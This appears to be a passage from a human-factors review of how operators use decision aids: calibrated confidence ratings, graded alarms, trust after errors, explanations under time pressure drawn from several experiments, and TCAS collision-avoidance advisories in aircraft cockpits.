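The improvement may have come from the better threshold rather than the extra colours. Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students treated yellow much like green, which turned the three colours back into a simple alarm with a stricter threshold. The figures in the table support this. If the plant had sounded a single alarm for the red and amber cases and stayed silent for the yellow ones, answering every alarm would also have led to about 17 mistakes. The extra levels are useful mainly when the operator knows the stakes better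 than the designer does. For example, if missing a fault is more than about five times as serious as a needless repair, even the yellow warnings are worth answering.

Graded alarms helped more when operators could check the raw data. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, used the same plant with and without access to that data. People trusted graded alarms more than simple ones and did better at both tasks. They answered 99 per cent of the graded system's red alarms and 31 per cent of its warnings, compared with about 70 per cent of the simple alarms. Access to the raw data improved decisions about alerts with both systems, but it worsened performance on the other task only with the simple alarm, presumably because people using the graded alarm knew which alerts were worth checking.

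These benefits don't always appear. The later experiment with 44 students showed no improvement in the ordering task. In four experiments on a cockpit display of nearby traffic, Colcombe found that graded alerts did not make up for the harm done by a low alarm threshold, which produced more false alarms and disrupted pilots' other tasks.

### Combining a rating with one's own judgement

In principle, an operator using an aid can be right more often than either alone by giving more weight to whichever has the stronger evidence. Suppose the operator alone is right 80 per cent of the time and the aid 93 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the exact strength of each one's evidence were known, the best combination would be right between 95 and 96 per cent of the time. Settling every disagreement by tossing a coin would give the right answer only 86.5 per cent of the time, worse than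 always following the aid.

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's use of a decision aid with seven modelled strategies that differed in efficiency. Participants judged whether a picture of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. In some experiments the aid also gave the strength of its evidence. Aided performance was closest to the two least efficient strategies, and it was about the same with and without the strength of evidence.

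*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested whether a different format would help. It gave the strength of the cue as a raw value, a likelihood ratio (such as 39 to 1), a confidence rating, or words with and without a graphic. Performance was similar with all of them. Operators seem to have difficulty combining the aid's uncertain judgement with their own, which they must do whatever the format.

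Soldiers face a version of this problem with combat identification aids, which help them tell friends from enemies. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people rely on such an aid when they know how reliable it is. Bartlett and McCarley cite it as one of several studies in which people adjusted how readily they responded according to what the aid indicated, but by less than they ideally should have. The students with the vehicle ratings also adjusted too little, agreeing with the confident proposals less often than they should have.

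### Does admitting error cost trust?

The largest experiments on this question studied people who read the news. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed in the UK, 1,484,000. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the true number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the statement. The range made no significant difference to trust.

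In the pooled data from the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number (0.03), and the sentence lowered it slightly (0.21). On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" found the rate less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

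Softer wording is no solution. Adding only the word "estimated" cost no trust, but readers also failed to notice that the number was uncertain.

In the second experiment, the most relevant to margins of error, Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and readers found the number about equally uncertain each time. The researchers suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was large. An operator who sees a margin of error without a tolerance to compare it with is in much the same position, and may react to the presence of the margin rather than its size.

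Other studies are less reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes mixed findings, including an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. Unlike news readers, who rarely find out whether a number was right, operators find out, often within minutes, and their trust depends heavily on what they see.

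### Trust after a mistake

Weather forecasts allow a better test, because people can compare each forecast with the outcome. In LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), students decided whether to salt roads on each of 120 simulated winter days. Salting cost $1,000, while not salting risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. Students could win real money for good decisions.

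One group saw only the forecast temperature. Two others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth saw the temperature and advice on whether to salt, which always recommended the best choice given the odds. In half the trials, the experimenter doubled the forecasts' typical error.

Among students who began with the more accurate forecasts, those who saw the chance of freezing trusted the forecasts more (2.6 and 2.8 on a five-point scale) than those who saw only the temperature (2.1). They also made better decisions: with accurate forecasts, their choices cost about $90 a day more than ideal ones would on average, compared with $140 for students who saw only the temperature. With inaccurate forecasts, the extra cost was $320 to $355 a day, compared with $521.

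Stating the uncertainty did not stop trust from falling when the forecasts got worse, and the fall did not differ significantly between the groups. This is good for a safety system, since trust ought to fall when accuracy does. More worryingly, stating the uncertainty gave no significant advantage, even later, to students who began with the inaccurate forecasts. Their average trust in the accurate forecasts was only 2.4, against 2.9 for students who had seen those first. An aid that performs badly in its first weeks may have trouble regaining trust, even if it states its uncertainty.

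The group with perfect advice did no better than the group with the temperature alone, and its trust in the forecasts was no higher. This was probably because good advice often looked wrong afterwards. If the chance of freezing is 25 per cent, salting costs $1,000 and saves $1,500 on average, but on three nights out of four the salt isn't needed. The students didn't know the threshold behind the advice, so they couldn't tell a sensible precaution from a false alarm.

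Showing the probability also had a drawback. When the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw this figure salted less often than those who did not, although salting was the right choice. A collision risk of 20 per cent may likewise seem too low to justify a turn. A system that proposes the turn should state why 20 per cent is enough, for instance because a collision would be far worse than a short detour.

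### Higher trust and better-matched trust

Explaining why an aid makes errors can also lead people to trust it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, trust and reliance rose, even when neither was warranted.

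General explanations probably make mistakes easier to excuse without helping anyone find them. A user who is told that "the system can be wrong when position reports are old" can understand why a proposal was bad, but can't tell from this whether the current report is too old.

When trust in an aid rises, it can move closer to the aid's real reliability or further from it. Suppose an aid is right 75 per cent of the time. One officer's estimate of that figure rises from 60 to 75 per cent, and another's rises from 75 to 90. Trust has risen by the same amount in both, but only the first officer's estimate has become more accurate. A questionnaire that scores trust from 1 to 5 can't distinguish these cases, because no score on it corresponds to "right 75 per cent of the time".

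McGuirl and Sarter used a better measure when they asked pilots to estimate the aid's accuracy. Researchers could also ask for a separate estimate at each confidence level. An operator who thinks "somewhat confident" proposals are right 30 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60, has a specific misunderstanding that training can correct. Researchers also need to measure operators' decisions separately because, as Lee and See point out, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

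### When a rating is worth showing

A rating is most valuable when the operator can check individual proposals but not all of them. Suppose there are 100 proposals with the same mix of ratings as in the vehicle task, and a check always reveals the truth. Each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 unit and each check as a loss of 0.2. The total loss is 25 units if the operator accepts everything unchecked, 20 if the operator checks everything, and 15 if the operator checks only the "somewhat confident" proposals. Of those 15 units, 10 come from the checks and 5 from wrong proposals accepted unchecked.

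In this example, the rating helps only when the burden of a check is between a tenth and two-fifths of the harm from a wrong decision. Below that range the operator should check everything, as students in the vehicle task more or less could, and above it checking isn't worthwhile at all. This would explain fairly well why ratings helped little in the vehicle task and why graded alarms helped most when people were busy and had access to the raw data, although Colcombe's results show that being busy is not enough.

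When there is no time to check, a rating can still help if some of its levels fall above the break-even value and others below it. But the designer could then often get the same result by withholding or reversing the doubtful proposals. The rating adds something only if the operator knows more than the designer about what is at stake.

All of this assumes that the rating is calibrated, and calibration in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. In the simulated plant, 30 per cent of containers were faulty and 88 per cent of red alarms were real. If the same detector went to a plant where only 3 per cent were faulty, about 35 per cent of its red alarms would be real. The detector would be as good as before, but anyone who still expected 88 per cent of red alarms to be real would be badly wrong. Developers therefore need to test ratings on cases that match the frequency and difficulty of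 those operators will meet, and repeat the test when conditions change. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, make a similar point about people, who have to readjust their trust whenever a system's performance fluctuates.

Operators can't be expected to discover poor calibration for themselves. If proposals rated 90 per cent are right only 80 per cent of the time, an operator who sees 20 of them will typically find 16 correct. A properly calibrated aid would get 16 or fewer right about one time in eight, so 20 cases are weak evidence of poor calibration. A calibrated aid would almost never get as few as 160 right out of 200, but an officer may not see that many proposals in a year.

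A language model that writes "90 per cent confident" needs the same test. The model generates that percentage as part of its text, and it need not match how often the model is right. Before operators see such figures, developers should collect a few hundred of the model's proposals for the task, group them by stated confidence and count how many in each group were correct. If the figures don't match, they can relabel the groups with the measured rates or leave the rating out.

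## Explanations when time is short

Most people in the experiments so far had more time than they used. Students in the vehicle task used about 11 of their 25 seconds. A tighter deadline can change how much of an explanation people read, whether they check the advice, and how readily they accept it. One of these can change without the others. An operator who reads every reason but checks none may miss a wrong proposal that someone who skips the explanation and looks at the map might catch.

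### Reading without a deadline

People often read little of an explanation even when nothing hurries them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted online whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an aid that was right 73 per cent of the time, and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people, about a quarter of whom saw suggestions without explanations. Half of the final choices took less than 5.9 seconds, and in 44.8 per cent of cases participants spent under 5 seconds on the explanation.

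The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those shown it, 87 per cent missed it. The suggestion in that task matched everyone's first choice, so nobody had much reason to read on. In general, participants took about half as long when the aid agreed with them.

The three explanation formats carried the same information but slowed people by different amounts. People took nearly twice as long with highlighting in the data table as with a suggestion alone, about three times as long with a bar chart, and about four times as long with a written explanation.

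Quick final choices were no worse than slow ones. Choices made in under 2 seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people finish easy cases quickly. Participants were right 66 per cent of the time before they saw the aid's suggestion and 72 per cent afterwards. The aid alone was about as accurate, so participants added almost nothing to it, even though they were not rushed.

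### Twelve seconds instead of 25

The most direct test of giving reasons under a deadline used the vehicle task. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per mission, with low or high transparency. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy and raised trust and usability but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

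Reasons can still help people in a hurry, despite that last finding. Suppose people with 25 seconds make 80 right decisions in 100 with low transparency and 85 with high transparency. If a shorter limit lowers both numbers by 6, they make 74 and 79. High transparency still adds 5 right decisions, but it doesn't reduce the loss from the shorter limit. Detecting a difference between two losses also takes more data than detecting either loss, so an experiment could miss a modest protective effect.

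A 12-second limit leaves many people too little time to work out the answer themselves, and some too little time even to check the Recommender's. When Tatasciore and colleagues allowed 25 seconds in a later experiment, correct decisions took 11.7 seconds on average with low transparency and 10.7 with high. If the students' individual averages followed a normal curve, about 45 per cent of those averages would exceed 12 seconds with low transparency, and about 35 per cent with high. In practice missions without advice, the students took about 14 seconds.

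The deadline and the reasons may also affect different kinds of mistakes. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss at 12 seconds as a fall in how often people detected the aid's errors. It is not surprising that transparency failed to offset that loss, because in this task it mainly helps people accept correct advice.

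### Following a reliable aid

When an aid is nearly always right, checking less can be a good response to a deadline. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024), people searched simulated medical images for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure varied from image to image in one experiment and between blocks of images in the other. When time was short, people working alone became worse at telling images with targets from images without them, while people with the aid did not.

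The aid had not made participants better at searching. The researchers had participants uncover parts of the image with the mouse pointer, so a computer could record how much they had looked at. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, by Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, used the same method with X-rays. Participants searched less under time pressure and less when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its recommendations without checking them thoroughly. At both levels of time pressure, participants with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone.

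*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports a simulated search for targets from an uncrewed aircraft, in which the experimenters varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People depended on the aid more when time was short, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues also cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Rice and colleagues, as a study that found more dependence under time constraints.

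A simple model shows how less time can lead to better results. Suppose that people with ample time replace the aid's answer with their own in 40 per cent of cases, and that their own answers are right 80 per cent of the time. In a hurry, they replace it in only 10 per cent of cases, and their own answers are right 65 per cent of the time. Suppose too that they cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong.

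| | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 65% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right decisions with ample time | 89% | 71% |
| Right decisions in a hurry | 92% | 65% |

The hurried people make worse judgements of their own when they use the better aid, but they interfere with it less. When they use the poorer aid, they give up judgements that were better than its advice.

The benefit also depends on how hard the task is without help. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009) found that people with ample time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have alone, while people under time pressure matched or beat it. The follow-up varied how hard the targets were to find and concluded that time pressure helped only when they were hard to find. This fits the model, since people who can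 easily find the target themselves lose little by overruling the aid.

Rieger and Manzey's participants, by contrast, never performed as well as their aid. To outperform an aid, people have to overrule it selectively, when it is wrong, which the model above assumes they can't do. The search tasks differed in too many ways to tell why only some people managed this.

In another experiment, from 2022, Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. Later papers describe the results differently. Salatino and colleagues report that time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid and that people agreed with many wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people relied less on the aid under time pressure. Both accounts can be true if people followed the aid less often overall but still accepted many of its mistakes.

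In a simulated missile-strike planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

One way to make people think before they accept advice is to withhold it until they have given their own answer. That takes time, so a deadline makes it harder to justify. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens, each with its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The aid recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an effective but suboptimal one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent. It also gave an intermediate symptom that led to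 its choice as the reason.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one of 60 seconds for each puzzle. The 60-second countdown turned red at zero, but people could keep working on the puzzle. For accuracy, the best medicine scored 1 and a workable one scored a half.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
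| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |

Without the timer, it made no significant difference on any measure whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first, and about equally accurate. They earned about 1.1 points a minute, compared with 0.8 for those who answered first. But they also gave the aid's answer more often when it was not the best one.

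Accuracy hardly fell even though overreliance rose from 41 to 59 per cent, partly because Swaroop and colleagues' definition of overreliance includes accepting a medicine that works but isn't the best. Half of the aid's failures were of this kind and still earned half a point. In the rescue example, this is like accepting boat 1 when boat 2 would be slightly faster but either would arrive within 20 minutes. The result would be more worrying if every failure of the aid meant that help arrived too late.

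In a smaller experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternating between working with and without a timer. One useful, unplanned finding was that once participants had worked against the timer, they stayed fast without it. Officers who train mainly under tight deadlines might likewise keep hurrying when they have time to check, although none of the participants were officers and the effect lasted only minutes.

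The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on which part of the decision is rushed. Cao and others (2023) asked people to count objects or solve spatial problems, then showed them an aid's recommendation and let them revise their answers. According to Swaroop and colleagues, cutting the time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the aid, while cutting the time for revision usually reduced it, with people mostly keeping their first answers.

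*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a study by Rastogi and others, in which people saw the aid's prediction at the start and more time helped them move away from wrong predictions. Psychologists call the pull towards the first piece of information *anchoring*. Time pressure seems to strengthen this pull, so it can cause overreliance when the aid's answer comes first and disuse when people form their own answer first.

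Showing the aid's advice first makes sense when the aid is reliable and seconds matter. Asking operators for their own judgement first is easier to defend when a wrong proposal would do great harm and they have time to give one.

### Who overrelies

The same order of advice may not suit everyone. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants at the midpoint into those who overrelied more on the aid and those who overrelied less. With or without the timer, a person's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second. Under time pressure, only the people who overrelied less were significantly more accurate than the aid alone.

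People who overrelied more also benefited from being slowed down on hard puzzles. In a group that received a random mix of layouts, their accuracy on these puzzles under time pressure was 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they answered before seeing it. People who overrelied less did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. This analysis was exploratory and involved at most a few dozen people.

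A system could in principle use an operator's record to decide when to show its advice. But the puzzles lasted only 20 minutes, and a habit that is stable within one session may not persist for a year. Questionnaires cannot yet replace the record. The paper reports only marginal links between overreliance and personality, and its statistics are hard to interpret. A correlation of −0.28 among 138 people would normally be clearly significant, but the paper gives a p-value of 0.07.

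### Pathologists with ten seconds

Trained people also shift their answers towards an aid's advice when hurried, though perhaps only slightly. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an aid that showed its own estimate, the cells it had detected and some explanatory examples. In each round, the specialists had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

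The researchers measured the weight that each specialist gave to the aid. If I is the first estimate, A the aid's figure and F the final estimate, the weight is |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|). A specialist who first said 20 per cent, saw the aid's figure of 40 and then said 30 would have given the aid a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise.

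Because people rarely give the same estimate twice, specialists can score above zero on this measure even if they ignore the aid. One who happened to say 25 the second time would score 0.25, and one who said 15, further from the aid's figure, would still score 0.17. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would raise the score even if the specialists gave the aid no more weight. The study had no second round without the aid, which would have shown how large this effect was. In a regression that takes direction into account, the aid's weight also rises, from 0.41 to 0.48, but variation in the first estimates can distort this result too.

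The countdown did not make harmful changes of mind more common. The choice of genetic test can depend on whether a sample has more than 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted cases in which a specialist's unaided estimate was on the correct side of that threshold but the specialist then followed the aid to the wrong side. There were 19 such cases in 280 with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. The average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made such mistakes more severe, but with 19 varied cases in each group, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

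The aid still reduced the specialists' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But of the 67 estimates that crossed the 25 per cent decision limit to agree with the aid, 29 became right and 38 became wrong. An aid can therefore reduce the average error and still do harm at the decision limit, where a tolerance would be most useful.

### Advice that arrives too late

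Experts under a deadline may also decide before the advice appears. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians listened to a recording of about 90 seconds describing each case, then had up to 30 seconds to decide on treatments such as a blood transfusion. In some cases, a display collected the main facts as they came up in the recording. In others, it also gave a recommendation and a risk estimate once the recording ended.

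In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the aid had correct advice, the clinicians answered and moved on before it appeared. In about half of all decisions, they chose an initial answer before hearing the detailed examination findings, and they changed an answer in only 11 per cent. They ran out of time in just 8 of 816 decisions, so the deadline was less of a problem than experts' tendency to make up their minds early.

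Clinicians who already had a wrong answer switched in 15 of 66 cases when correct advice appeared. Those who already had a right answer switched to wrong advice in 2 of 31 cases, which is much less overreliance than in the alien puzzles, where people had no expertise with which to judge the aid's advice.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when clinicians had both the facts and recommendations as when they had no support. The recommendations probably did not produce all of this gain. Among final answers chosen before the recording ended, 64 per cent were correct with this display and 55 per cent with the display that gave only the facts, although the two displays were identical until then. Corrections made after the recommendations appeared would widen this gap slightly by removing some early mistakes from the count, but there were only 16 of them. Chance or differences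 between the cases may account for the rest of the gap.

All the clinicians worked against the clock, so the experiment cannot isolate the deadline's effect. It does show a problem with advice that waits for complete information. In the rescue example, if the system took another minute to confirm the vessel's position before proposing a boat, the coordinator might already have sent one. The system could instead make a provisional proposal earlier, with its conditions ("boat 1, unless the vessel is more than 0.8 km nearer boat 2"), and then confirm or withdraw it.

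### Military officers with four seconds

Salatino and colleagues set the shortest deadline in these experiments, 4 seconds. They had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack a group of enemies. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation. They attacked in 96 per cent of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent where it was clearly unjustified, and 60 per cent where killing enemies also risked serious harm to civilians or infrastructure.

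The paper reports no effect of the time limit or the recommendation on how often participants attacked. This is weak evidence that the officers resisted the aid, because the analysis doesn't separate right from wrong recommendations or show how often anyone followed them. Two officers could attack equally often while one followed every recommendation and the other followed none.

Participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average fell from 75 to 69 when they had a recommendation, and from 73 to 71 when they had 4 seconds instead of 15. The effect of the shorter deadline was small but significant, and it was clearest in the scenarios with a moral conflict.

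### Why the results differ

The reliability of the aid explains much of the disagreement. In the search tasks with highly reliable aids, people who checked less lost little or gained. With less reliable aids, hurried people accepted more bad advice, both in the search for targets from an aircraft and in the alien puzzles. A designer therefore can't tell whether increased reliance under time pressure will help without knowing how reliable the aid is.

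Whether a person can check the advice in the time available also matters. Someone searching a large image may not have time to cover it all, so following a good aid is sensible. In the vehicle task, a check takes about 11 seconds, so the difference between having 12 and 25 seconds matters. Reasons help most when a person has time to check the advice only if the display makes checking quick. With less time, reasons may only make the advice look better supported.

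Advice probably influences experts less than beginners. The pathologists gave the aid about 0.06 less weight for each step up a four-step scale of experience, so the most experienced would give it about 0.18 less weight than the least experienced. That is three times the apparent effect of the countdown, although only two participants had under five years' experience. The trauma clinicians also mostly kept their own answers. But none of these experiments gave experts and beginners the same task under the same deadlines, so differences between the tasks could explain part of the contrast between the two groups.

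### What fits into 5, 12 and 25 seconds

These experiments give only a rough idea of how much a display can usefully contain. None compared the same explanation at 5, 12 and 25 seconds, and most gave participants one decision at a time with no other work.

| Time to decide | Most relevant evidence | What a display can probably use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | Students chose well between three colours of alarm in the simulated chemical plant | The action and a single limit or rating |
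| 12 s | About the average time for a correct decision in the vehicle task, with lower accuracy than at 25 s | The action, with reasons as symbols and numbers that match the map |
| 25 s | About twice the average time in the vehicle task | The full working behind one proposal |

The 5-second row is the least certain. The students in the plant had no data to read or check. Pilots have about five seconds to begin responding to a collision-avoidance order (see *Collision-avoidance advice in aircraft cockpits*), which leaves them no time to evaluate a chain of reasons.

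Reading speed sets a stricter limit for prose. At four words a second, a comfortable pace for simple text, the 47-word notice that withdrew boat 1 in an earlier section takes about 12 seconds to read, and the coordinator then needs time to think about it. "Boat 2, leave within 1 minute" takes a second and a half. An operator who is also talking on the radio or watching other traffic needs longer to read either message.

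### Tolerances under a deadline

These experiments varied the time available together with the reasons shown, the order of the advice or the reliability of the aid. None tested a stated margin of error. The clinicians saw a risk estimate, but always with a recommendation and under a time limit, so the estimate's separate effect is unknown.

Tolerances would arguably suit short deadlines better than reasons do. In the vehicle task, a line such as "vehicle 1 is best unless it loses more than 5 minutes" would spare a hurried participant from working out whether an overlooked storm changes the choice. This would help more in missions with two equally important scores, where working that out takes more arithmetic.

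But a hurried operator might mistake "5 minutes" for the margin of error, or assume that somebody had checked the limit because it was stated. Either mistake could make stating a tolerance worse than stating none.

The vehicle task could settle this with few changes. One group would see the reasons alone, another the reasons with the tolerance, and a third the tolerance alone, each with 12 and 25 seconds. Some of the Recommender's errors should fall just inside the tolerance and others just outside, to show whether participants use it.

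To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the correct rejection rate from 60 to 70 per cent, such an experiment would need about 350 wrong proposals per condition. If one proposal in four is wrong, that is 1,400 missions per condition, or 28 people completing 50 each. The actual number would be somewhat higher because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Testing whether the tolerance raises that rate by 10 percentage points more at 12 seconds than at 25 would take about twice as many missions in each condition.

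## Collision-avoidance advice in aircraft cockpits

When another aircraft comes too close, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instructs an airline pilot to climb, descend or level off. The pilot has about five seconds to start responding, which is close to the shortest deadlines used in laboratory studies. TCAS is the best-recorded case of an urgent automated proposal, because ground radar can pick up both the instruction and what the aircraft does next. European radar data suggest that many pilots respond late or weakly, though the number depends heavily on how analysts score a response.

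### From warning to order

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with each aircraft's altitude. It estimates the time to the closest point of approach by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. In 25 seconds, two aircraft close 6.25 nautical miles at 900 knots but less than one nautical mile at 120 knots. Basing alerts on time avoids the weakness of the Navy's response manager, whose bars looked the same however fast the aircraft was approaching.

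Pilots typically hear "Traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). This traffic advisory helps them look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. If the danger remains, they get a *resolution advisory* (RA), an instruction to manoeuvre vertically, such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

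On an Airbus A320, a red band on the vertical-speed scale marks the speeds to avoid and a green band marks the speeds to fly. Some RAs show only a red band, and the pilot simply has to stay out of it. The Boeing 737-800 instead has a red outline on the artificial horizon around the pitch angles to avoid, with no green area.

The bands show the pilot how much the aircraft's vertical speed can vary, but not how wrong the other aircraft's reported altitude could be, or how late the pilot could start responding, before the order stopped working.

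### Five seconds and a quarter of a g

TCAS calculates those limits from an assumed *standard pilot response*, in which the pilot starts to manoeuvre within 5 seconds and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. For a Climb RA, the required speed is usually 1,500 feet a minute. At 0.25 g, vertical speed changes by about 483 feet a minute every second, so an aircraft in level flight reaches 1,500 feet a minute in 3.1 seconds.

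Suppose TCAS orders a level aircraft to climb 25 seconds before the closest approach. The aircraft stays level for the assumed response delay of 5 seconds, gains about 40 feet while accelerating, and then climbs at 25 feet a second. By the closest approach it has gained about 460 feet. Each extra second of delay reduces this gain by 25 feet, so if the aircraft needed to gain only 400 feet, the pilot could start about 2.4 seconds later than assumed. The cockpit display doesn't show this tolerance or the assumed delay.

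TCAS rechecks its resolution advisory every second and changes it if necessary. It can strengthen the advisory ("Increase climb"), weaken it once the aircraft are far enough apart ("Level off"), or reverse it ("Descend, descend NOW").

Pilots have less time to respond to a reversal. EUROCONTROL asks them to respond within 2.5 seconds in *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), a bulletin for pilots and controllers. The *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, which airlines can use to score their crews, assumes a vertical acceleration of 0.35 g. At that acceleration, going from a climb of 1,500 feet a minute to an equally fast descent takes 6.9 seconds, including the 2.5-second reaction time.

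When both aircraft have TCAS and one isn't complying, version 7.1, the current standard, waits at least 10 seconds after the initial RA before reversing it, so that the pilot has time to obey. It issues no such reversal in the last 4 seconds. With 4 seconds left, a pilot who responded as assumed would have 1.5 seconds to manoeuvre and move the aircraft only about 13 feet from its previous path.

### When the other crew does something else

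If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. Each crew's advice is good only if the other crew follows theirs, or at least doesn't do the opposite.

On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS ordered a Tupolev 154 to climb and a Boeing 757 to descend. The controller, who didn't know about these instructions, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

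TCAS could already reverse an RA that was failing. But version 7.0, which both aircraft had, did not do so if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically while converging, which could happen when both descended. EUROCONTROL found up to seven cases a year in which this weakness prevented a reversal.

TCAS version 7.1 checks whether its own aircraft is following the advisory. If it isn't, TCAS uses the aircraft's observed vertical speed instead of the expected response, which allows a complying crew in the other aircraft to get a reversal. This is a working example of the monitoring loop described in an earlier section, with the pilot's response as the monitored condition.

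TCAS also depends on the other aircraft's transponder. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil while flying towards each other at the same altitude. Both had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without the crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect it. All 154 people on the Boeing died. Neither crew received an RA, and they could not tell from its absence that TCAS was no longer protecting them from a collision with the other aircraft.

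### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

Before version 7.1 of TCAS II, the most common resolution advisory (RA) was the spoken order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant reducing the rate of climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute, as shown on the instruments. Some pilots increased the rate instead, which made the conflict worse. EUROCONTROL found up to 23 such errors a year.

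It was the only RA whose spoken words did not make the manoeuvre clear. Red and green bands showed which speeds were safe, but a startled pilot could start moving the controls before reading the bands. The wording is a convincing explanation for the mistakes, but the number of mistakes alone doesn't prove it. This RA made up as many as two-thirds of all RAs, so it would have produced many of the mistakes even if its wording had been no worse than the others'.

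Pilots could also cause trouble by obeying a TCAS limit on climb rate exactly. Suppose an aircraft was climbing at 2,500 feet a minute towards its cleared level, the altitude the controller had approved, and TCAS limited it to 500 feet a minute. A pilot who concentrated on staying in the green band could continue slowly through the cleared level, towards the aircraft above. That aircraft might then get a resolution advisory to climb.

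Version 7.1 replaced the order with "Level off, level off", which always means 0 feet a minute. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that this is sometimes a stronger reduction than necessary. The designers narrowed the range of permitted vertical speeds so that the order would have only one meaning. This was probably the right choice when pilots have five seconds to respond, because levelling off early does little harm compared with the harm that climbing or descending faster could do.

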